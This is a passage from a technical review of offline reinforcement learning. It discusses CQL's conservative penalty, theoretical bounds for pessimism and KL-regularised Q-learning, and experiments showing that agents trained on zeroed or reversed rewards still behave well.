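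Müller and colleagues fixed the penalty weight at 1 and kept the best of three seeds by validation score. In the appendix, they mention a higher learning rate for the regularised networks but list 0.002 for both regularised and unregularised ones, so training may have differed in more than the penalty. But the same pattern held for two other network designs, and a fivefold gain seems too large for a difference in learning rate to explain.

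A more precise version computed a separate lower bound for each action, using an estimate that never exceeds the true remaining cost. It scored 69.4 instead of 69.3. Ranking the teacher's action first evidently mattered far more than the estimated gap between it and the other actions.

Training used known costs as targets, with no bootstrapping, so inflated values could not spread from one state to another. The gain must come from making the network distinguish between actions, which supports Goo and Niekum's explanation of why uniformly random actions helped their offline penalty. The gain also depends on an optimal teacher. With a mediocre one, the same term would teach the network to prefer mediocre actions, much as CQL does on the medium datasets.

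### Is pessimism necessary?

The theoretical case for pessimism rests on a short argument. Jin, Yang and Wang (2021), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, subtract from each estimated value an allowance $\Gamma$ for its possible error. For a single decision, let $q$ be the true values and $\hat q$ the estimates, with $|\hat q - q| \le \Gamma$ for every action. If the agent chooses the action $\hat a$ with the highest $\hat q - \Gamma$, and $a^*$ is the best action, then

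$$q(\hat a) \ge \hat q(\hat a) - \Gamma(\hat a) \ge \hat q(a^*) - \Gamma(a^*) \ge q(a^*) - 2\Gamma(a^*).$$

The bound on a pessimistic agent's loss depends only on the uncertainty about the best action. An agent that simply maximises $\hat q$ can lose up to $\Gamma(a^*) + \Gamma(\hat a)$, where $\hat a$ is the action it chooses, and it tends to choose actions whose estimates are badly wrong. Over many steps, the pessimistic agent loses at most the sum of $2\Gamma$ along the path of the best policy, so the data need to cover only that path.

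This theorem supports pessimism in general more than it supports CQL, because CQL's penalty depends on an action's share of the data, whereas sampling error depends on the number of examples. If an action makes up 1 per cent of the visits to a state, CQL applies the same penalty whether the data contain 100 examples of it or 10,000, although the error is ten times smaller with 10,000.

Hao, Jiang and Qiu proved in *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (October 2026) that Q-learning can learn faster, and without pessimism, if the agent instead maximises reward minus $1/\eta$ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. (This $\eta$ is not the optimism weight.) The best policy is then proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,e^{\eta Q(a)}$.

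For a single decision, it is easy to see where the speed comes from. The best achievable value is

$$F(Q) = \frac{1}{\eta} \ln \sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\, e^{\eta Q(a)},$$

and its slope with respect to $Q$ is the best policy. An agent that acts on an estimate $\hat Q$ loses the gap at $Q$ between $F$ and its tangent at $\hat Q$. That gap depends on the square of the error and is at most $\tfrac{\eta}{2}\max_a (Q(a) - \hat Q(a))^2$. With $\eta = 1$ and an error of 0.1, the loss is at most 0.005. Under the ordinary objective, the same error can flip the choice between two actions and cost up to 0.2.

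Errors in $Q$ shrink with the square root of the amount of data, so the loss shrinks in proportion to the amount itself. Halving the loss takes about twice as much data instead of four times as much. For $S$ states, $A$ actions and episodes of $H$ steps, the algorithm without pessimism comes within $\epsilon$ of the optimum with a number of samples of order

$$\frac{\eta\, e^{\eta H(H+1)} H^8 S A\, C}{\epsilon},$$

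ignoring logarithms. Here $C$ is the largest ratio between how often the best policy and the data visit any state and action.

The exponential factor makes this bound useless in most settings. At $\eta = 1$ and $H = 10$, the factor is about $6 \times 10^{47}$. Reducing it to $e$ requires $\eta = 1/110$, and the best policy can then change the odds between two actions by at most 10 per cent relative to the reference policy. When Hao and colleagues add a pessimistic allowance, the exponential disappears and the bound becomes $\eta H^7 S A\, C/\epsilon$. Both are upper bounds, so the method without pessimism may need much less data than its bound suggests.

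The two results do not conflict, because the known lower bound of order $H^4 S C/\epsilon^2$ applies to the ordinary objective and the faster rate applies to the regularised one. Both require data that cover the target policy. But the regularised optimum gives some probability to every action that the reference might take, so the data must contain all of those actions in the states that the optimum visits. With a uniform random reference, the data must contain every action in those states, so the faster rate does not apply to datasets with missing actions, which CQL was designed to handle. If the behaviour policy is the reference, the data cover its actions automatically, and the method is closely related to TD3+BC. It keeps the policy near the data instead of using a value penalty.

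### Good behaviour from wrong rewards

A high score does not prove that an offline agent has learned from its rewards. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained offline agents on benchmark data after replacing the rewards with zeros or reversing their sign. On many datasets the agents still behaved well. They argue that pessimism gives an agent an incentive to stay where it has data, and that people tend to collect data in which staying there is good behaviour.

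When every reward is 0, CQL copies the data. Setting all Q-values to 0 removes the Bellman error, so only the log-sum-exp penalty favours one action over another, and that penalty is an imitation loss. On expert data, imitation alone scores about 102 points.

CQL's locomotion scores of 100.4 on expert data and 57.8 on medium data are close to what imitation achieves, so they provide almost no evidence about its use of rewards. Its 72.0 on medium-replay data, where imitation scores 24.8, is better evidence. But Hopper and Walker2d episodes end when the robot falls, so even on this data an agent might do well just by avoiding states from which the data show no way to continue. Retraining with all rewards set to zero would separate the effect of this avoidance from the effect of using rewards.

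The same robustness is useful when a reward function has small mistakes and no one can test the policy safely. It can also hide a serious mistake, because the agent behaves acceptably for reasons unrelated to the reward. If the developers then weaken the conservative penalty when they begin online training, the agent starts to pursue the reward as written, and the mistake first shows up in the real environment.
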